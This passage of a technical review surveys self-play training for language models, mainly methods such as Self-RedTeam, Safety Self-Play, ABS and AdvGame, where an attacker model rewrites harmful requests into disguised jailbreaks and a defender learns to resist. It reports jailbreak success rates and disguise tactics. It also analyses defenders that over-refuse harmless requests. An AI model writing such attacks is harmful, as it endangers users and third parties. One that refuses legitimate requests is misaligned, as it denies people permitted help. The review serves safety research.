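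| Qwen2.5-3B, DRIFT | 44.00 | 47.29 | 48.35 | 48.60 | 48.74 | – |

In all three cases, SPIN peaked in the second or third round and then got worse. The original four rounds showed no such decline, possibly because of tuning. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds, raised β in the final one, and kept the previous round's answers in the training data. A developer could also stop at the peak, but would need to use a benchmark's labels to find it.

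### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE replaces the comparison within each pair with two separate questions. For every answer, the model in training acts as a classifier that estimates whether a person or its predecessor wrote it. This is an older statistical technique called noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by telling real samples from artificial ones. With equal numbers of human and old answers, the estimated probability that an answer is human is 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g is again log(p_new / p_old). The loss for a pair is

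log(1 + e^−g_human) + log(1 + e^g_old).

In the earlier example, doubling the human answer's probability and halving the old answer's lowers this loss from 1.386 to 0.811. If the human answer's probability instead halves and the old answer's falls to an eighth of its earlier value, the loss is 1.216. SPIN's loss is 0.626 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a rise in the human answer's probability from a fall that is smaller than the old answer's. When Wang and colleagues tracked both probabilities during the first round, SPIN made the human answers less likely, while the old answers' probability fell faster. SPACE made the human answers more likely.

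The new loss also works better when the two answers are identical. It is lowest when the probability of that text doesn't change, so training on such a pair keeps the probability stable. But the optimum is still the distribution of the demonstrations, so they still limit how good the model can become.

On Mistral-7B, SPACE finished 3.1 points above SPIN's best round. It raised the GSM8K score from 37.68 to 46.02 and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 23.63 to 35.90. More important for saving human labels, SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations also outscored supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000. Generating seven answers for each human answer raised the first round's average from 50.18 to 51.06, but the advantage had disappeared by the third round, and training took almost four times as long.

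On Zephyr-7B, SPACE led SPIN's best round by only 0.75 points, which may partly reflect a weak rerun of SPIN. On the six benchmarks in the original SPIN study, SPACE gained an average of 4.3 points over five rounds, whereas Chen and colleagues reported that SPIN gained 5.0 points in four rounds from the same model. The two teams' test set-ups evidently differed, since their scores for the starting model differ slightly. Still, the comparison suggests that a well-tuned SPIN may come close to SPACE on a model that has already learned from the demonstrations. The evidence for SPACE is stronger on the original Mistral-7B, where SPIN barely worked.

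### Training only where the answers differ

Longer answers create another problem, because an old answer may be mostly right. Suppose the reference summary is "Anna moved the meeting to Friday because Tom is away", and the model writes "Thursday" instead of "Friday". The words before the day cancel out of SPIN's loss because they have the same context in both answers. The words after it don't cancel, because they follow different days. SPIN therefore makes "because Tom is away" more likely after "Friday" and less likely after "Thursday", even though those words are correct.

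DRIFT finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both answers, even with gaps, and removes it from each. It then applies SPIN's loss to the remaining tokens, in this case "Friday" and "Thursday". A second loss trains the model to give every token of the reference a high probability somewhere in its answer.

Liao and colleagues trained on 82,000 examples from five collections of Chinese and English texts. Their tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the masking helps more than the second loss. After one round, SPIN averaged 46.03. Adding only the second loss raised the average to 46.49, adding only the masking raised it to 46.99, and adding both raised it to 47.29. As with SPIN, the model needed new answers to improve much further. Three more passes over the first round's answers never raised the average above 47.45, but a second round with new answers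 raised it to 48.35.

DRIFT beat SPIN's best round by 2.6 points on a measure of shared words. The second loss trains the model to use the reference's words, so part of the gain may reflect closer copying of vocabulary rather than more accurate summaries. The model's general abilities didn't suffer, with its average on five standard benchmarks going from 61.47 before DRIFT to 62.58 after four rounds. An eight-billion-weight Llama model gained even more on the summaries, from 45.15 to 55.04, but the round-by-round comparison with SPIN covers only the Qwen model.

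*Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* describes a similar problem, in which a model's rejected answers contain more good tokens as the model improves. Its method, SWIFT, uses a stronger teacher model to set how much each token counts. This could work even where the two answers use different words for the same thing, which DRIFT's matching would miss. But training then depends on a stronger model in every round, whereas SPIN needed one only for its demonstrations.

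### A team of earlier versions

SPIN's reference is always the latest version of the model, whose answers are the hardest to distinguish from the demonstrations. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TPAW, which also uses older versions. TPAW computes a loss against each past version and trains the current model on a weighted sum of these losses. One set of weights adjusts how much each target answer counts, and another adjusts the influence of each past version. Both sets of weights can vary between examples.

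Older versions of the model write answers that differ more from the targets, which should keep the gap between the two from closing. They are also weaker opponents, which is the usual drawback of training against a mixture of past versions. Adjustable weights can limit their influence when the model has little left to learn from them.

Li and colleagues report that TPAW outperforms existing methods across several base models, but its later rounds add little. Between the first round and the third, the average on one group of six tests rose from 57.27 to 57.65 for one base model and from 65.44 to 66.14 for another. On a second group of six, where scores were much lower, the averages rose from 13.87 to 14.82 and from 19.18 to 20.75. None of the four averages fell in any round, but a three-round test would have missed SPIN's decline on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, which began only in the fourth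 round.

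## How can one model be both attacker and defender?

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues first released in June 2025, uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender. The two roles differ only in their instructions, which tell the attacker to rewrite a seed prompt and the defender to answer a user. SPIN also uses one set of weights for two players, but neither player writes prompts.

Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because two would double the memory needed. They also wanted the model to find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker's patterns. But training a model to refuse may also make its attacks milder.

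### How a round is scored

The attacker rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones. The rest go to the defender unchanged, so it receives equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts of each kind. Before writing a prompt or an answer, each role writes out reasoning that its opponent never sees. This lets the attacker plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can consider a request's purpose. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker writes a prompt requesting help with a scam aimed at people who have lost their jobs. The defender reasons that companies shouldn't ask applicants to invest money, and its answer warns about the signs of such scams.

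The two roles play a min-max game:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average r(prompt, reply).

Here r is −1 for a harmful reply and somewhere from 0 to 1 for a safe one. The attacker tries to lower the average r, and the defender tries to raise it. The training reward has one part for harm and another for refusal, both based on labels from the WildGuard classifier. The game is zero-sum on both parts, as Jaques explained in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), a talk about the project.

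| Request | Reply | Winner if only harm counts | Winner if wrong refusals count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Defender | Defender |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | Attacker | Attacker |
| Harmless | Refusal | Defender | Attacker |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Defender | Defender |

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth −1, and half of the requests are harmless. If only harmful answers count as losses, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, the highest possible score. If wrong refusals also count as losses, its average drops to 0, while a defender that refuses only harmful requests still averages 1. The two scoring rules differ only on harmless requests, so they would be identical if every seed were harmful. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy for the defender in such a game.

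The attacker's reward for keeping the seed's intent stops it from provoking refusals by turning harmless requests into harmful ones. But this reward only checks that the rewritten request matches the seed's label, so the meaning can still change. In one example, a question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge became a quite different, though still harmless, question about which "cryptic prophecy" triggered the Cambodian civil war. A last, smaller reward encourages both roles to keep their reasoning and answer in the required format.

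### Training both roles at once

The update uses REINFORCE++, a variant of PPO. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes that it omits the extra network for predicting scores. Unlike GRPO, it needs only one output per prompt. Liu and colleagues compare that output with the rest of the batch, separately for each role, and found this separation particularly important for good performance.

Suppose, for example, that the defender wins nine rounds out of ten, with rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If both roles share one average, it is 0, and each of the nine failed attacks gets an advantage of −1. Training would then push the model away from almost everything it writes as an attacker, including attacks that nearly worked. If attacks are compared only with other attacks, their average is −0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.6. Each failed attack then gets about −0.33 and the successful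 one gets +3, so the attacker learns mainly from its one success, and the defender likewise learns mainly from its one failure.

Optional fine-tuning protects the quality of ordinary conversation. Alongside the game, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 30,000 harmless requests and the starting model's answers to them. Those answers came without hidden reasoning, so the researchers showed the model each request and answer and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led there. The classifier then removed harmful answers and wrong refusals, less than 3% of the total. This fine-tuning needs no new human answers, though the requests come from existing collections.

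A full run took about two to four hours on four H200 chips. On the eight-billion-weight Llama model, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for training the defender alone. The attacker's rewrites added 50% more training samples. With the additional fine-tuning, both versions took about three and a half hours.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. Suppose instead that some prompt still gets a harmful reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward can be no higher than −1. But a defender that refused everything would earn at least 0 against any attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusing everything, which is impossible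 at equilibrium.

The argument assumes that refusal never scores below 0, that the judge recognises every harmful reply, and that play reaches equilibrium. The first assumption conflicts with the training reward, which penalises refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues respond by allowing only defenders that never wrongly refuse, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But their proof uses a defender that refuses every request, which this rule excludes. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. Such a defender exists in theory, provided that every request is clearly either harmful or harmless.

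The proof also assumes a fixed reply to each prompt, while chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. For a defender that does this, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If safe replies to a prompt earned 0.25 on average, a fifth of all replies could be harmful and the average would still be 0. The stronger guarantee holds if every safe reply, including a refusal, scores exactly 0, because then safe replies can't offset a harmful one.

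Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a description of equilibrium and don't claim that training will reach it. Their results suggest that it didn't. At equilibrium, the attacker couldn't do better by changing its attacks. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection, still drew harmful replies 21% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. The attacker could therefore have done far better by copying prompts from WildJailbreak.

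### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained five models. Three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model had already had ordinary safety training, and the fifth was a version of the Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. Their 14 benchmarks are 11 fixed tests, drawn from seven collections, and three programs that adapt their attacks to the model. The table shows each model before and after Self-RedTeam with the additional fine-tuning. The last column shows AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares the answers with GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

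| Model | Harmful replies to plain requests (WildGuardTest) | Harmful replies to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | Wins against GPT-4o (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
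| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The paper's headline claim is that Self-RedTeam improves the safety of models with ordinary safety training "by up to 95%". That figure matches the ordinary Llama model's result on plain requests, where the rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 2.2% to zero on the same test. So the largest relative gains were on requests that the models already handled well. On disguised requests, the Llama model's rate fell by 68% but still ended above 21%. Jaques also said "up to 95%" at first, but concluded that the procedure is "actually 95% safer", which the results don't support.

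She put the increase in refusals at only 5%. This appears to refer to the ordinary Llama model's result on disguised harmless requests, where the share it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. Its rate of wrong refusals therefore quadrupled, from 1.6% to 6.4%. That increase is still small relative to the gain in safety, and the same model answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests than before.

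The results were less consistent against programs that adapt their attacks. PAIR, which rewrites a prompt in response to the model's replies, succeeded 30.5% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 18.5% after training. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, defeated the original on 44 of 50 harmful goals and the trained model on 40. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only one message, so it's not surprising that the defence carried over poorly to longer conversations.

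### Does the attacker need to adapt?

The most important comparison for self-play is with a defender trained alone on fixed requests. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for all five models, and the table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. DAN is a set of prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, and IFEval measures instruction-following.

| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, DAN | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
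|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 33.4% | 74.3% |
| Defender only | 59.4% | 12.4% | 98.5% | 22.9% | 63.9% |
| Self-play | 31.8% | 5.8% | 94.0% | 20.7% | 65.8% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 37.3% | 17.1% | 95.2% | 31.7% | 72.6% |
| Defender only, plus fine-tuning | 56.6% | 21.4% | 99.2% | 35.6% | 67.4% |
| Self-play, plus fine-tuning | 48.9% | 22.2% | 97.9% | 34.9% | 68.4% |

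Self-play clearly produced the safer model when neither method used the additional fine-tuning. That fine-tuning restored conversational quality but reversed much of the safety improvement and narrowed self-play's lead. With it, self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, but slightly worse on DAN for all four that had ordinary safety training. The seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so self-play's most consistent advantage was on a test closely related to its training data.

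The defender trained alone may also be a weak comparison. All the seeds were plainly worded, so without an attacker to rewrite them, this defender apparently never saw a disguised request in training. The results therefore show that practice on disguised requests helps. To show that the attacker has to keep adapting, the researchers would also need to train a defender on a fixed set of disguised attacks.

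Whether hidden reasoning helped depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play without it kept conversation and instruction-following scores close to the original, and was still safer on both tests than the recommended version with fine-tuning. The Llama model trained without it answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests and refused the rest. Hidden reasoning raised the share answered to 85.2%, and fine-tuning raised it further to 93.6%.

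Scores on knowledge tests barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score went from 71.7% to 71.9% after the full training. But IFEval scores fell by 6 to 9 points for the four models that had ordinary safety training, so Jaques's claim that the method works "without impacting capabilities" is too strong.

### More varied attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, much as Perez and colleagues had done. The attacker soon settled on a few tricks that worked, and many of its rewrites no longer matched their seeds. Self-RedTeam's attacks scored 17.8% higher on a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning. Once a defender learns to resist a repeated trick, the attacker has no reason to keep using it.

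OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker by their main tactic, using a published list of 35. The attacker trained alone set the request in a detailed story or context in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of Self-RedTeam's. Liu and colleagues measured the spread as an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H = −Σ p·log₂ p is the entropy and p is each tactic's share. It was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

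Most of this advantage comes from avoiding collapse. By a similar measure, attacks from self-play were only about 4% more varied than an untrained model's. But they were harder for the untrained model to predict, with a perplexity of 24.7 instead of 8.6. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token.) Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of new strategies, but odd wording would also raise perplexity, as the question about the prophecy suggests.

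### Did the training judge also mark the tests?

WildGuard provided the rewards during training and also scored replies in several of the tests, so a model that had learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes would have looked safer than it was. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this did not happen.

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. Its safety improved further on most tests, and the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. If the original gains had come from exploiting quirks of WildGuard, changing the training judge should have reduced them. Self-play also helped against the three adaptive attacks, which used other judges, GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a HarmBench classifier for the other two.

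Their remaining argument is weaker. They say that four of the collections, including XSTest and DAN, rely on labels fixed in advance instead of a classifier. But those labels can only show whether a request should be refused. Something still has to determine whether the model refused it, and the paper's appendix describes sending the answers to a harmfulness or refusal classifier. Overall, the gains probably don't come from exploiting WildGuard, although any blind spot the judges share would go undetected.

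### Replaying past failures

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind SPACE, addresses this with Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both roles but also revisits its past failures. The team calls this the first use of self-play for the safety of language models, though Self-RedTeam preceded it.

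The attacker receives one of 5,000 harmful goals and writes a prompt to achieve it, and the defender replies. A language model with a written list of prohibited uses then scores the reply from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

attacker: (score − 1) / 4, defender: (5 − score) / 4.

They always add up to 1 rather than 0, but one side's gain is still the other's loss. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, its goal goes into a pool for another attempt. If the defender's is below 0.5, the attack prompt goes into a second pool. The method chooses which cases to replay by giving each one a priority:

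priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of cases in the pool and n is how often the method has replayed this one. The first term favours cases that the model handles badly, and the second favours those it has seldom revisited. With about 80 cases, the size at which both pools levelled off, a case with a reward of 0.25 that the model has never replayed gets a priority of 3.71. A complete failure that it has replayed once gets only 3.09. For the first few replays, then, the method mostly takes turns through the pool, and the severity of the failure matters less.

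A case leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5, which for the defender means a score of 3 or lower. But in the final tests, Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack. A case can therefore leave the pool while the defender still gives a reply that would fail the test.

The experiments tested four models with seven or eight billion weights each against six kinds of attack, and also included versions with one feature changed. The rates below are averages over the six attacks.

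| Version | Successful attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks, Mistral3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| MART | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Separate attacker and defender, with replay | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| One model, no replay | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| One model, cases replayed at random | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Full Safety Self-Play | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Replay accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Choosing which cases to replay by priority rather than at random made a clear difference on Qwen2.5-7B but very little on Mistral3-8B, where random choice did better against three of the six attacks. None of the versions trained a defender alone on the same goals, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from having an attacker.

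All of the training goals were harmful, so the defender could earn full marks by refusing everything. The trained models refused about a quarter of the requests in OR-Bench, a test of safe requests that models tend to refuse. This was a lower rate than any of the four other defences in the comparison. Wang and colleagues give no rate for the undefended models, so it is unclear how much of this over-refusal the training added. General ability also suffered. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, a much larger drop than any Liu and colleagues found on that test.

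The attack success rates in the two studies aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 30.5% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, while Wang and colleagues report 80.4%. That gap is far larger than the differences between many defences, so Safety Self-Play's lower final rates don't show that it's the stronger method.

Training one model for both roles also means that anyone who releases the defender releases the attacker with it. When Wang and colleagues used their trained Qwen2.5-7B to attack other models, it succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, two commercial models from 2024. Jailbreak-R1, a specialised attacker, had similar success rates of 57.5% and 32%. Liu and colleagues suggest instructing a released model to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's instructions, adding a classifier to monitor its outputs, and requiring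 people to agree to terms of use before they download it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the instruction and the classifier, so those two safeguards protect only a model that its developer still runs.

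## Should the attacker and the defender share weights?

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play both train a single set of weights to attack and defend. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object that Self-RedTeam's defender can reach equilibrium by refusing everything, and that attack training and defence training interfere when both change the same weights. Only the interference is a reason to give each role its own weights, because a separate defender could also settle on refusing everything.

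### A defender that always refuses

La Malfa and colleagues analyse the simplified game behind Self-RedTeam's safety theorem, in which a refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the request. If the attacker sends only requests for which no reply can score above 0, such as undisguised requests for help with a crime, a defender that refuses everything can't improve its score. The attacker can't do any better either, so these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

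The paper compares this defender with an "oracle" that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as helpfully as possible. Against the same attacker, the oracle also scores 0. The two payoffs are equal, as they must be at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, although the paper presents them as the lowest and highest a defender can get at equilibrium. The two defenders differ only on harmless requests, which this attacker never sends, so the rewards would not move training from one to the other.

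The rewards used to train Self-RedTeam also penalise wrong refusals, so a defender that refused everything could increase its reward by answering harmless requests and wouldn't be at equilibrium. The objection therefore applies to the theorem, which guarantees safety but not usefulness, and not to the game Liu and colleagues trained their models on.

The penalty still allows a lot of over-refusal. Suppose the defender estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful, and that answering a harmful request always produces a harmful reply. If the harm and refusal parts of the reward are each worth 1 point, refusing earns 2p on average and answering earns 2 − 4p. Refusing is better whenever p is above one third, so a defender that maximizes its reward would refuse some requests that are nearly twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. One Llama model trained with these rewards, but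 without hidden reasoning, refused almost half of the disguised harmless requests. But the Self-RedTeam models that La Malfa and colleagues tested answered more than 99% of such requests.

### Do the two roles' updates collide?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the attacker's and defender's updates interfere when the two share weights. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, training makes that attack more likely while also changing the weights to remove the weakness it exploited. As a result, they argue, the shared model moves away from attacks it already resists without finding stronger ones, and becomes only self-consistent.

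Moving away from failed attacks can't be the problem on its own, since reinforcement learning does this to any attacker, including one with its own weights. The argument depends on the collision, and the derivation of that needs repair. The paper defines the defender's objective J_D as the average reward and the attacker's objective J_A as the average of its negative, with the same weights θ writing both the attack and the reply. For every choice of θ, then, J_A = −J_D, and the full gradients (the directions in which the weights should change) cancel:

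∇J_D + ∇J_A = 0.

Taken literally, the stated objectives would never change the model, because the attacker's and defender's gradients would sum to zero. The paper's formula gives a nonzero sum because it takes the defender's gradient only through the reply and the attacker's only through the attack. The formula describes the training correctly, since Self-RedTeam trains each role only on the text it wrote, but it doesn't follow from the stated objectives.

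A version that does follow treats the two roles as separate copies that happen to start with the same weights. Let u_A be the direction that most improves the attacks against the current defender, and u_D the direction that most improves the defence against the current attacker. A shared model moves by η(u_A + u_D), where η is a small learning rate. Measured against the opponent's old weights, the improvements are approximately

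attacker's gain = η(|u_A|² + u_A·u_D),

defender's gain = η(|u_D|² + u_A·u_D).

With separate weights, only the squared terms remain. The product u_A·u_D is negative when the two directions conflict and positive when they agree. If both directions have length 1, each role learns half as fast as it would with its own weights when the product is −0.5, and one and a half times as fast when it is +0.5.

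Sharing could therefore hurt both roles or help both. The product would be negative if learning to refuse makes a model reluctant to write attacks, which it may. But learning how people disguise requests may also help the model recognize disguised ones, which would make the product positive. La Malfa and colleagues do not measure this product. They also leave the role instructions out of their analysis, though these matter a great deal because a different instruction for each role can let the model learn to behave quite differently in the two, and the updates may then hardly affect each other.

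### One base model with two adapters

The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and gives each role a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 weights instead of a million. Training the attacker changes only the attacker's adapter. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's rewards, so it does not address the first objection.

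La Malfa and colleagues tested ABS on three sizes of Qwen2.5. The five columns after the model's name show the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful replies. The last column shows the average score on five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | WildGuardTest, disguised | WildGuardTest, plain | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | XSTest harmless requests answered | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
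| 3B, untrained | 28.2 | 11.9 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 96.0 | 74.5 |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 5.6 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| 3B, ABS | 12.2 | 1.9 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 95.2 | 73.8 |
| 7B, untrained | 27.9 | 4.0 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 0.2 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| 7B, ABS | 16.9 | 1.0 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.6 | 1.7 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 98.4 | 87.4 |
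| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 0.5 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| 14B, ABS | 13.1 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 87.4 |

ABS is clearly better on the smallest model, where it was safer on every test and lost almost none of its reasoning ability. The advantage is gone by 14 billion weights, where the shared model did better on four of these five safety tests and ABS gave slightly more harmful replies to plain requests than the untrained model. If colliding updates were a general fault of sharing, the larger models should suffer from it too, unless their extra capacity lets them keep the roles apart.

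The comparison also uses a weak result for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues reported that the 7B model gave harmful replies to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, far below the 72.6% in this retest and also below ABS's 75.6%. Besides separating the roles, ABS trains far fewer weights than Self-RedTeam, freezes the base model, and uses learning rates twice as high for the attacker and six times as high for the defender. The experiments don't include the natural control, a single adapter shared by both roles. Freezing the base could by itself explain why the 3B model kept its reasoning ability.

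The evidence that ABS produces stronger attackers is better. In a cross-play test, each method's attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests and sent them to the other method's defender, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the replies. ABS attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. Cross-play results also depend on how weak each defender is, so attacks on the same untrained model are a cleaner comparison. In that test, ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

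Part of that gap has little to do with finding new weaknesses. According to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts, the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often commented on how to improve the prompt instead of writing an attack. ABS's attacks were also much longer, averaging about 250 tokens for the 7B model, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. They varied more in wording than Self-RedTeam's, but about as much in meaning.

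The adapters also introduced a new failure, in which the model collapsed during training. With rank 32, the 7B model had improved on most tests after 50 training steps, but by step 100 it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the classifier counted every WildJailbreak attack as a success. La Malfa and colleagues say that collapsed models typically repeat exclamation marks, which would hardly help an attacker, so the high success rate may reflect the classifier's errors more than any real danger. Their main results use rank 16 for the 7B model and rank 32 for the other two, with a longer run for the largest. If they chose these settings after seeing the test scores, the results would make ABS look better than it is.

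### Two separate models

Another option, which takes more compute, is to train two full models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) do this with AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, partly because they believe a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be an unsafe defender. They also point out that a shared model may refuse to attack. A separate attacker can start from a different model. In their Llama experiments, they started the attacker from a version with its refusals removed, because the ordinary one wouldn't write attacks.

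AdvGame also changes the game. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a safe redirection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for getting the wrong kind of good reply. With a harmful seed it wants the defender to comply, and with a harmless seed it wants the defender to deflect the request. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker has no reason to aim for it. Each round then goes as follows:

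1. The attacker writes two versions of the seed prompt, and the defender writes two replies to each.
2. A judge model picks the better reply to each version.
3. The judge compares the two versions by the defender's better replies, and a version that has changed the seed's meaning loses to one that hasn't.
4. Each model trains on its own winning and losing texts, with a loss like that of direct preference optimisation.

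The judge compares two texts at a time because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them consistently. Its only other task is to check that the meaning is unchanged. AdvGame also generates its texts with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which keeps either opponent from changing abruptly.

Paulus and colleagues claim that this game has exactly one equilibrium, but their proof doesn't rule out several. They reason that the KL penalty gives the defender a single best strategy for each request, whatever the attacker does, and that the attacker then has a single best strategy too. But the defender sees only the rewritten request. If the same wording could come from either a harmful seed or a harmless one, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each.

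La Malfa and colleagues briefly describe two related designs from early 2026. MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, gives the attacker and defender separate full sets of weights to reduce conflict between their updates. TriPlay-RL, by Tan and colleagues, adds an evaluator as a third role to make training more stable. ABS hasn't been compared with either design, so although it needs fewer resources than full separation, it hasn't been shown to be safer.

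### What a stronger attacker adds

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, takes further advantage of separate weights by first training the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The attacker and defender then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays fixed. GPT-4.1 also scores the replies, rewarding the defender for withholding harmful content and for answering harmless requests helpfully. Unlike in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker never rewrites the harmless requests, so the defender trains on them only in their original form.

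All results below are for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from Paulus and colleagues. The first four columns again show the percentage of harmful requests that received harmful replies.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
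| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

AdvGame is the safest of these defenders, but it refuses almost a fifth of XSTest's harmless requests, which the untrained model mostly answered. AdvGRPO avoids these extra refusals but stops fewer of the disguised attacks. Both are much safer than Self-RedTeam, but they also use different judges, rewards and training algorithms, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from separate weights.

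The two AdvGRPO rows isolate the effect of making the attacker larger than the defender, which isn't possible when the two share weights. Doubling the attacker's size lowered the rate of harmful replies on all four tests, with the largest drop, from 31.7% to 21.2%, on WildJailbreak. But the defender also answered fewer of the disguised harmless requests, down from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Further experiments, which removed one part of the method at a time and ran each version three times, suggest that the attacker's head start also matters. Without it, harmful replies on WildJailbreak rose from an average of 21.8% to 32.1%. Resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so an untrained attacker soon loses nearly every round, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Combining the reward scores without first putting them on a common scale raised the rate to 30.4%. But the standard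 deviations between runs of these two versions were 17 and 15 points, so the results are stronger evidence that training became erratic than that it became worse on average. Switching roles after every step instead of every ten made little difference on WildJailbreak, where the rate was 22.9%.

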